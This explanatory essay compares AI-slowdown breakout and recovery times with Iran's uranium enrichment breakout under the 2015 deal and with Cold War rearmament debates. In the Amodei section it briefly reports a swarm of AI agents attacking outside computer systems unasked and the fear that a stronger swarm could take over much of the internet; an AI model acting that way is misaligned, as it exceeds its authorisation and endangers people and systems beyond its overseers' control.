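# Breakout time and reversibility: how quickly a state could recover after slowing frontier AI

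## The question and the terms it needs

Breakout time is how long a state needs, once it starts to exceed the limits in an arms agreement, to gain the advantage those limits exist to prevent. The term comes from nuclear nonproliferation, where the negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran wanted to keep Iran at least one year away from having enough material for a bomb. The same concern arises for artificial intelligence if a state slows its most advanced AI work because it thinks the work has become dangerous, while a rival carries on, or promises to slow and then cheats. The first state has to notice, decide to respond and speed up its own development again before it falls permanently behind. Slowing down is a fairly low-risk precaution if the state can do this reliably, but otherwise one wrong guess about the rival could do lasting damage to its position.

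*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date (in 2026, models like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), together with the work that produces their successors. That work runs on *compute*, which means chips, data centres and electricity. Developers use compute both for *training*, which builds or improves a model, and for *inference*, which runs a finished model for its users. A government can stop training without stopping inference. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation focused on AI risk, notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that companies could stop building anything stronger tomorrow and people could go on using today's models exactly as they do now. But both activities happen in the same buildings, and *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, argues that an outside observer cannot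 tell a data centre that is training a model from one that is answering questions about recipes.

*Restraint* is a deliberate slowing or pausing of frontier AI development, by one state or by agreement. It rarely means a complete stop. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that caps the compute used to train a model, and points out that models would keep improving even under a cap lower than what developers commonly use, because training data and algorithms would still get better. The important question is therefore how much slower a restrained state advances than its rival. *Breakout* is an advance beyond agreed limits. A government might do this openly, after announcing that it is leaving the agreement, or secretly, by training a model in an undeclared data centre.

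### Two clocks and one condition

Breakout time is how long a violator takes, from the start of its breakout, to hold the advantage. *Recovery time* is how long the restrained state takes, from its decision to resume, to regain its relative position. A policy can change one without changing the other. Export controls on chips may lengthen a rival's breakout time, but they do not get idle laboratories at home working again. Keeping those laboratories staffed shortens recovery time but does not slow the rival.

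Before recovery can begin, time passes in other ways. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of a breakout until the other side has evidence it accepts. *Decision delay* runs from that evidence to a government's decision to respond. *Restart delay* runs from the decision to resume until development is back at its former pace. The basic condition for safe restraint is then

detection delay + decision delay + restart delay < breakout time.

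In an invented example, a violator starts a secret programme on 1 January. The restrained state needs three months to obtain evidence it accepts, one month to decide and two months to bring its developers back to full pace, so it has recovered by 1 July. If the breakout time is 12 months, the state has six months to spare. If it is five months, the violator gains its advantage on 1 June, a month before the state recovers. Even an instant decision would leave no time to spare, because detection and restart together take five months. The *response window*, the time left for detection and decision, is the breakout time minus the restart delay. It is ten months in the first case and three in the second.

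The condition is a minimum, though. On 1 July the restrained state is back at its old pace, but the violator has done six months of extra work. Meeting the condition prevents the loss only if a competitor at full pace is enough to deny the violator its advantage. A cautious planner would replace restart delay with recovery time in the formula. If recovery in the invented example took nine months, the sum would be 13 months, and the case that passed with six months to spare would fail by a month. That version is probably too strict, since a state that is catching up may deny its rival a decisive advantage well before it draws level. But a planner who counts only the restart assumes that the violator's lead doesn't matter much, which needs to be justified in a field where AI systems help to build their successors.

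### Spending a lead, or catching a cheat

A state can restrain itself alone or as part of a bargain, and the timing problem differs between the two.

Unilateral restraint uses up an existing lead. The rival has made no promise that it could break, so the relevant duration is *catch-up time*, which is how long a follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If the leader is seven months ahead and stops completely, a follower that holds its pace catches up in seven months. If the leader drops to half speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after 14 months. Both calculations assume that the follower's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. But part of the follower's progress may be *diffusion*, which is progress that comes from the leader's published, copied or leaked knowledge. A follower that relies heavily on diffusion would slow down once the leader had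 nothing new to copy.

Mutual restraint leaves the lead roughly where it was as long as both sides comply. The danger is a violation that nobody catches in time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a June 2026 post, which Olson and Schechner reported for *The Wall Street Journal*, that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. The company concluded that a pause makes sense only if it is widely respected and somebody can verify that everyone has stopped.

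The choice between these two forms already shapes the American debate. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that urges the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories say that competition keeps any single company from slowing by itself. US companies and officials make the same argument about countries, fearing that a slowdown by the United States alone would give China the lead.

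### How far ahead the United States is

How much unilateral restraint the United States could afford depends first on the size of its lead, and the published figures measure different things.

Drawing on work by Emberson, Finke puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best from China, the next closest state. The figure compares models that developers have actually produced. Finke uses it as an assumption, provided that existing trends continue.

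US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a much larger estimate in November 2026, but for hardware. Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the most advanced chip Nvidia may sell them under licence, because China wants to build its own supply. Bessent said the Chinese are "probably many years behind" in that effort, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending his government's export controls and didn't explain how he reached the estimate.

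Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave no number for the gap. He said at a panel covered by the American broadcaster VOA that the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Such a belief may affect the prospects of an agreement more than the true gap does, because a government that thinks it can win has less reason to stop.

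A lag of seven months in models and a lag of many years in chipmaking can both be right, because a country with poor chips of its own can buy foreign ones, rent computing power abroad, or train its models on the outputs of better models, a practice called distillation. On 16 November the US Commerce Department targeted the second route with rules that restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. If the rules hold, the chipmaking gap should have more effect on the gap in models, and catch-up time should grow. For a slowdown that began now, the seven-month figure is more useful, since it describes finished systems. But a seven-month lag covers a bigger difference in what the models can do when progress speeds up, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

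### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Amodei made that observation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), the essay that did most to bring a slowdown into mainstream discussion. He gives two reasons for slowing. First, AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that a more capable swarm with the same disposition might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

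By pacing he does not mean a halt to training. Companies would take the time they need to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
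- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. For China, as The New Indian Express describes it, the essay sets out four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

Amodei writes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But if the leading country delays for longer than its lead, the follower will arrive first unless it slows too. For example, with a seven-month lead, the United States might reach some critical level in January 2028 and China in August 2028 (these dates are invented). A one-year American delay would move the American date to January 2029, five months after China's. The result would be the same whether the United States stopped for a year or spread the delay over a longer period of slower work.

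Amodei thinks a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation, all of which would lengthen catch-up time. A column in The New Indian Express describes a tension in his proposal, which would have the United States slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The column cites a game-theoretic preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut. This is a fair objection to relying on export controls for cooperation, but a weaker one to relying on them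 for time, because a laggard with fewer chips may try just as hard to catch up and still take longer.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it is delaying the initial training of its own next model by at least six weeks. It also reports that Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. One such wait is much shorter than a seven-month lead. Three in a row would total six to nine months if developers lost all of that time, but they probably would not, since other work continues.

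Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI, thinks this falls far short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that very low risk requires many years of slowdown and that the American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, but the plan to pause first also depends on whether American developers could restart before the lead was gone.

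### What the United States and China have agreed

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI) and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

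Such a channel could be valuable in an accident, but it would do little to shorten detection delay in a breakout. It carries only what a government chooses to send, and a cheating government will not report itself.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release, as well as the alerts, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA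 reported that this understanding appears in none of the written statements from the talks. It concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit what either country can build.

Trump's position is unclear. According to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he said after the meeting that both leaders want regulations. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he had declared that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. McGuire thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

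Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December 2026, they have announced no limit on frontier AI development, whether on training compute, model capability or the pace of work, so neither country can break out in the strict sense. An American slowdown that began today would be unilateral and would draw on a lead of perhaps seven months.

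## How breakout time was calculated for Iran's uranium programme

Governments could negotiate over Iran's breakout time because they could calculate it. They needed to know how much enriched uranium a bomb takes, how much work goes into enriching it, how much of that work Iran had already done, and how fast its centrifuges could do the rest. Breakout time ends when the country has enough material for a bomb, even though it would still have to build the weapon. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes making the material as the most difficult step.

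### Enrichment and the amount for one bomb

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Iran turns uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it very fast in centrifuges, so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 gathers near the wall and the gas closer to the middle becomes a little richer in U-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link many of them into cascades, in which each stage feeds the next.

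For Iran, the standard end point of breakout time was having enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. That amount comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, whose "significant quantity" is 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% U-235). At 90% enrichment, that is 27.8 kg of uranium. The agency describes a significant quantity as roughly the amount with which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for manufacturing losses and is not the same as a critical mass.

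Most of the effort in enriching uranium to 90% comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are U-235. To reach 3.5% U-235, a plant has to remove about 800 of the other atoms. It removes another 165 to reach 20%, and then only 27 more to reach 90%.

### The calculation

Separative work measures how much sorting an enrichment plant does. Its unit is the separative work unit (SWU), and engineers rate a centrifuge by the number of SWUs it does in a year. The calculation assigns each kilogram of uranium a value that depends only on x, its share of U-235:

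V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)).

The value is zero at 50%, where the isotopes are as mixed as they can be, and rises towards either end as the uranium gets purer. A plant takes in feed and puts out a product and some waste. Its separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f).

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of U-235 in each. No uranium is lost, so F = P(p − w)/(f − w) and W = F − P.

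Suppose that a plant starts from natural uranium (f = 0.00711), makes 90% product and leaves 0.3% U-235 in its waste. Each kilogram of product then needs about 218 kg of feed and leaves 217 kg of waste. The three values are V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, so the work per kilogram is

1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU.

One significant quantity therefore takes about 5,360 SWU and six tonnes of natural uranium. In March 2015, Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, and each did between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At 1 SWU each, they would take 7.1 months to do 5,360 SWU. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, used a round 5,000 SWU in a Washington Institute fact sheet from that month, *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, and gives six to seven months. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the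 Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives 6.8 months.

If the same plant starts from uranium that Iran has already enriched to 3.5%, each kilogram of product needs only 28 kg of feed. V(0.035) is 3.085, and the work falls to 71 SWU per kilogram. The total is about 1,980 SWU, which 9,000 machines would do in 2.6 months. Heinonen gives three months. Nearly two thirds of the work is done before the breakout begins. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, who call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". Starting from 20% would take only about 510 SWU, and starting from 60% about 130.

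A larger stockpile shortens breakout time by reducing the work that remains, at least until there is enough for a whole bomb. More or better centrifuges do the remaining work faster. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* rates two later Iranian models, the IR-2m and the IR-4, at 3 to 5 SWU a year, so a thousand of them can replace several thousand IR-1s.

Cascades set up to make reactor fuel don't produce uranium enriched to 90% in one pass. The operator can run the product through the same machines again in batches, or can reconnect the cascades to one another. *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser 2008) simulates both routes for a typical first-generation machine. Either way, the real breakout time depends on how quickly the operator can rearrange the plant and how many machines break, which the SWU total doesn't include.

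### How the 2015 deal reached about a year

The US government estimated that before the negotiations, Iran could have produced the material for a bomb in two to three months. Barack Obama told his negotiators to extend that time to at least one year, and the one-year minimum had to last for at least ten years, according to officials in the White House's *Background Conference Call on Iran* (2015).

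Iran concluded the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) has the text as an annex. Three of its limits determine the breakout time:

- Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all IR-1s, for ten years. It could have about 1,000 more installed but not enriching uranium.
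- It could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms, for 15 years. Its stock had been about 10,000 kg.
- It could not enrich above 3.67%, also for 15 years.

The formula shows why the negotiators needed to limit both centrifuges and the stockpile. The table gives the months needed to produce one significant quantity, assuming each IR-1 does 1 SWU a year and the waste contains 0.3% U-235.

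| IR-1s running | Natural uranium only | With 300 kg of 3.67% gas | With ample 3.5% uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 (all that Iran had installed) | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 9,000 (those working in early 2015) | 7.1 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| 5,060 (the JCPOA limit) | 12.7 | 10.5 | 4.7 |

Iran would have been less than five months from a bomb's worth of uranium if it had cut its centrifuges but kept its stockpile, and about three months away if it had given up the stockpile but run every centrifuge. Only the two limits together bring the time near a year. The simple formula then gives 10.5 months, or 12 if the centrifuges average 0.87 SWU, which is within the range Heinonen reports. The official estimate must rest on similar assumptions. For an earlier version of the deal, with 6,500 centrifuges and 500 kg of gas, Heinonen calculated seven to eight months and asked which parameters the US government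 was using.

The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* put Iran's new breakout time at 12 months or more. It reported that by 16 January 2016 Iran had shipped 25,000 pounds of enriched uranium abroad and removed two thirds of its centrifuges.

These limits suited a country that wanted to keep some enrichment but not produce reactor fuel on an industrial scale. The Wisconsin Project estimates that making one year's fuel for Iran's Bushehr power reactor would take about 126,500 IR-1 centrifuges, 25 times the number the JCPOA allowed. A plant of that size could instead produce the material for about 25 bombs a year, so Iran could not have fuelled Bushehr itself while staying a year away from a bomb.

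The year had to cover detection, decision and response, which Heinonen groups into detection time and action time. If Iran did not try to hide its activity at a declared plant, he expected inspectors to notice within two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's board to need another week or two for a formal step such as a referral to the Security Council. If Iran did try to hide it, confirmation would depend on laboratory analysis of environmental samples, which would take at least two months, plus another month for a second set. He also expected that disputes and paperwork could easily take several months, so he thought only three or four months of the year would be left to act.

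The response could be renewed sanctions, which the JCPOA let the other parties restore quickly, or military force as a last resort. Either would have to stop the violator, because the other governments had no paused programme of their own to restart.

### What the critics said

The measure excludes the time Iran would need to build a bomb, and the Obama administration was open about this. One official on the White House call said that they were counting only the production of material and that the usual definition, time to a weapon, would give a longer estimate. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) lists the remaining steps: turning the gas into powder and the powder into a metal core, assembling the device, and fitting it to a missile. Former US officials have said this could take about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment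 from June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to make the material and about two years to make a bomb.

So the official figure overstates how close a bomb is. But the later steps are easier to hide and harder to measure than enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association. If inspectors can watch centrifuge halls but not a metal workshop, it makes sense to stop the count at enrichment.

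It is also odd to calculate breakout time for only one bomb. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* argues that a state with a single untested device invites a pre-emptive strike and has nothing left to retaliate with. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (2025) assumes instead that Iran would want at least five warheads, the goal it set itself decades ago. A breakout to several bombs takes longer and gives others more chances to detect it.

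#### Secret plants

A more serious objection is that the calculation covers only plants that inspectors know about. If Iran built a secret plant, the number of centrifuges at its declared sites would be a poor guide to its breakout time. Heinonen calls this a "sneak-out" and considers it the hardest violation to detect. Iran could also do only part of the work in secret, by making low-enriched uranium in a known plant and diverting it to a small hidden one for the last, easy stage of enrichment. Heinonen points out that the Russian centrifuge programme ran for years without detection and that North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant came as a surprise.

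American officials replied that the deal addressed secret work through monitoring rather than through the one-year breakout time. Inspectors would track uranium from ore concentrate onwards and watch the workshops that made centrifuges, so a secret programme would also need a secret supply chain.

In *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, David Albright (2015) found this monitoring probably adequate for the first 10 to 15 years if governments fixed some weaknesses. He spent most time on the procedure for suspicious sites, which allowed up to 24 days before inspectors got in. He judged that Iran couldn't hide a plant with thousands of centrifuges in that time, but could probably move and disguise one with tens of advanced machines, or at most a few hundred. Iran already had experience hiding evidence. In 2003 it spent months cleaning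 Kalaye Electric, a secret research site, but inspectors still found enriched uranium in a ventilation duct that nobody had replaced. At another site, Lavizan-Shian, it demolished the buildings and scraped away the earth, and the IAEA found no nuclear material.

#### Stored centrifuges and other assumptions

Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas disputed the breakout calculation. The deal let Iran keep roughly 14,000 centrifuges in storage, and he thought it "laughable" to assume that a country racing for a bomb would leave them there. Brookings agreed that Iran would use them but replied that installing and balancing thousands of delicate machines takes a long time. Iran had added about 6,000 in its fastest year.

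That part of the Brookings reply helps less than it seems to. If Iran installed machines at its record pace of 500 a month from the first day of a breakout, the table's assumptions would give breakout times of about 8.8 months instead of 12.7, and about 7.6 instead of 10.5. If the one-year target can still be defended, it is because inspectors would see the work almost at once, as Brookings also argued. Installing the machines would therefore shorten both the breakout time and the delay before detection. Brookings opposed Kuperman's proposal to destroy the stored machines because Iran would then ask for factories to make replacements, and a legal centrifuge industry would hide an illegal one.

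Less dramatic assumptions also affect the estimate. If each IR-1 does 0.75 SWU a year instead of 1, the estimate rises from 12.7 months to 17. Using a third more natural uranium and leaving 0.4% U-235 in the waste would instead reduce it to 11 months. If a skilled designer needs less than 25 kg of U-235, the time falls in proportion, though Brookings doubted that Iran would risk everything on a smaller first bomb. The United States had its own IR-1s to test, according to a *New York Times* report cited by the Arms Control Association, so its estimate of their output was probably good. Outsiders had much less information about the advanced models. "About a year" is a fair summary of such a calculation, but the difference between 11 months and 13 means little.

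#### Creeping over the limits, and outlasting them

Iran could also move closer to a bomb gradually, by letting its stock of low-enriched uranium grow past the cap. Albright calculated that about 5,000 IR-1 centrifuges produce some 100 kg of low-enriched uranium gas a month, a third of the permitted stock, so Iran would have to dilute or export uranium almost constantly to stay within the cap. Every extra 300 kg would shorten its breakout time by about two months. He wanted governments to prepare smaller penalties for small violations, since it would be hard to restore all the sanctions over a few weeks of surplus gas.

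The limits were also due to expire. Obama himself said that in years 13 to 15 "the breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero" (quoted in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*). The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) describes Iran's plan to build up advanced centrifuges in years 11 to 13, with apparently no limit on the numbers of two of the models after that. Albright thought that breakout could then take days and that inspectors might not notice until Iran already had the material. The administration replied that many of the inspections would continue and that a future president would have all the same options. That is a weak answer on timing, because if breakout took only a few days, a president would have almost no time to use those options, even with good inspectors.

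#### What the number can't measure

Breakout time measures capacity, not intent. From 2019 to 2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about 12 months to between three and six, yet the US State Department saw no Iranian decision to build a weapon. The Arms Control Association concludes that governments should address the reasons a country might want a bomb as well as the technical barriers to building one. That seems sensible policy, but breakout time is still useful for estimating how long others would have to respond if a country decided to build a bomb.

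### After the American withdrawal

Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran had been keeping to the deal's limits, and in January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still put its breakout time at about a year. In May 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits one at a time, telling the IAEA in advance each time. In January 2020, Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* said of Iran's current breakout time, "I don’t know, and neither does anyone else who is speculating publicly right now."

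By June 2020, Iran was enriching uranium to 4.5% with more than 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred advanced centrifuges, and it had 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium. The formula gives a breakout time of just under four months for the IR-1s alone, if the whole stock is treated as enriched to 3.5%. Published estimates ranged from three to six months.

Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. It had about 440 kg at that level when Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants.

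It also ended the inspections. The IAEA had been inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily. It stopped when the bombing began, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November, according to the text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and its most intense fighting eased in April.

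In its report dated 13 November 2026, the agency said it can't verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium, and that it lost "continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched stock more than a year ago, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The agency therefore can't rule out that Iran has diverted material, but this doesn't mean that Iran has done so. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile remained near the Isfahan enrichment plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026).

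Iran declared that plant in 2025 but has never let IAEA inspectors in, and the agency is "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Inspectors have visited the Bushehr power station, but Iran rules out regular monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Both military campaigns followed IAEA findings, so Iran now has a reason to see inspections themselves as a danger.

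Nobody outside Iran can give a reliable breakout time, because neither the accessible stock nor the number of working centrifuges is known. We can still use the formula to estimate it if we assume that Iran can reach the missing 60% uranium and has a plant of 300 advanced centrifuges, though nobody has shown publicly that either is true. The missing uranium contains about 265 kg of U-235, more than ten significant quantities. Enriching one significant quantity to 90% would take about 130 SWU, which 300 machines rated at 4 SWU a year could do in five or six weeks. Albright thought Iran could move a plant of about that size within 24 days.

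*Coming Up Short*, a set of deliberately crude calculations by strategicsimplicity, finds that even a deal that removed all of Iran's enriched uranium and installed centrifuges would add less breakout time than the JCPOA did, because Iran has learned to build better centrifuges since 2015. To match the yearly output of the 5,060 IR-1s that the JCPOA allowed, Iran would need only 1,000 to 1,700 centrifuges rated at 3 to 5 SWU.

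## What earlier arms restraint shows about resuming in time

A state that has slowed its own AI work may have to restart it while a rival is already moving. The governments watching Iran's centrifuges never faced this problem. Nuclear strategists began to study such races in the early 1960s, when diplomats were discussing complete disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union provided a real example when both stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 and the Soviet Union resumed first, in 1961.

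### Schelling's rearmament race

In "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (1962), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that governments that scrap their weapons still know how to make them. Disarmed states could therefore rearm, and a state that expected war would have a strong reason to do so before its enemy did. A disarmed world would be stable if the first state to rearm gained little by it, and unstable if a short lead let that state dictate terms to the others.

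The size of the lead depends on how fast the other side reacts and how fast each side can build:

head start = detection delay + decision delay + (follower's rebuilding time − leader's rebuilding time).

Suppose that two disarmed states each need ten weeks to build a first bomb and can then build one a week (all these numbers are invented). One of them starts in secret. The other notices after three weeks and takes a week to decide to respond, so it starts four weeks later. The leader has four bombs before the follower has its first. If the follower needed 16 weeks to build its first bomb instead of ten, it would finish that bomb ten weeks after the leader finished its own first.

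Four bombs might be decisive if the follower does all its work in two plants that the leader can destroy, but they probably wouldn't be if it has spread the work over forty sites.

Schelling returned to the subject after several former American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, revived the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) complains that hardly anybody in the new movement had asked what would happen if a major war broke out after abolition. He treats possession of the bomb as a matter of degree, and compares it to Switzerland's army, which doesn't really exist but could exist tomorrow if the country decided today. He thinks a proper description of a country's nuclear status would be a schedule of how many weapons it could produce by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two, while India, which has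 made them before, might take a few weeks or less.

He also expected governments to cheat a little. The plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, so he thought any responsible government would keep some available for a crisis and assume that others did too.

Schelling concluded that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", because every former nuclear power would rush to rebuild. The first to succeed might bomb its enemies' laboratories and demand surrender while it went on building, or it might threaten to attack unless they let its inspectors in to find and dismantle their programmes. He expected constant drills, hair-trigger mobilisation plans and lists of targets. He could imagine one better outcome, a crash "rearmament agreement" under which all sides built small arsenals and inspected one another, but he thought only that it "might, just might" be possible.

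In a reply, *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) traces this fear to the "seemingly limitless power" that nuclear weapons have in Schelling's argument. That is the right assumption to question, because if the first few bombs don't decide a war, a state has much less reason to race for them.

### Can the ability to rebuild deter?

The formula for the head start also gives a reason to stay ready. Suppose the follower in the example notices nothing until the leader announces a finished bomb. It is then defenceless for 11 weeks, the time it takes to decide and rebuild. If it could rebuild in one week, it would be defenceless for only two. A state that can rebuild quickly loses less even from a complete surprise, and a rival that knows this has less to gain from attempting one.

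Jonathan Schell built a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons on this idea in *The Abolition* (1984). Governments would give up their weapons by agreement but keep the knowledge and facilities to make new ones. A state that cheated would know that its victim could rebuild and strike back. The plan also allowed defences against nuclear attack, so that a small hidden arsenal would be less useful. Michael Mazarr's "Virtual Nuclear Arsenals" (1995) stops short of abolition. Under its proposal, the nuclear powers would take their weapons apart and store the components separately under inspection, so that no state had a usable weapon but each could reassemble some within days or weeks.

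Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who credited nuclear weapons with keeping the great powers at peace, thought virtual arsenals would sacrifice a form of deterrence that worked. He considered existing deterrence reliable because no leader could doubt that the other side had usable weapons. Under the proposal, each state's safety in a crisis would depend on reassembling its weapons in time, and none could be sure that its rivals had declared everything.

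Schelling accepted part of the case for readiness. He thought former nuclear powers might deter one another from rearming by making it known that they would promptly do the same. But a state could also respond to a rival's rearmament by rushing to build one weapon and using it on the rival's nuclear facilities.

He had a more practical objection to separating warheads from missiles, which several governments' advisers were proposing in 2009 as a safety measure. An enemy can disable a missile kept apart from its warhead by destroying the missile, the warhead or the transport that would bring them together. Central storage makes this easier. The inspections that reassure a rival about cheating make it easier still, because a state can't keep a storage site secret from potential attackers once inspectors visit it.

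The two camps differ mostly in what they assume about the race to rebuild. Schell and Mazarr assume that rivals would rebuild at roughly equal speed, so that cheating gains little time, and that the means of rebuilding would survive an attack. They also regard fast rebuilding as a safeguard, while Waltz and Schelling worry that it leaves leaders too little time to think. Waltz and Schelling expect one side to be better prepared than the other, and Schelling expects the first few weapons to be used against the other side's factories. Each of these assumptions could be true of one pair of countries and false of another. In AI, the means of restarting include very large data centres, which a government cannot easily hide and cannot move, so a paused AI programme looks more like Schelling's case than Schell's, at least on vulnerability.

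### The test moratorium of 1958–61

President Dwight Eisenhower announced on 22 August 1958 that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, the date it was ready to begin talks on a test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union both rushed to test before the deadline, and the Soviet Union carried out its last tests just after it, on 1 and 3 November. Neither country tested for the next 34 months.

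The nuclear test moratorium had no signed treaty and no inspectors to check compliance. In August 1959 the Soviet Union pledged not to test unless the Western powers did. That December, Eisenhower said the United States was now free to resume testing but would give notice first. France had promised nothing and began testing in 1960. After its fourth test, in April 1961, the Soviet negotiator at Geneva said that more French tests might compel his country to resume.

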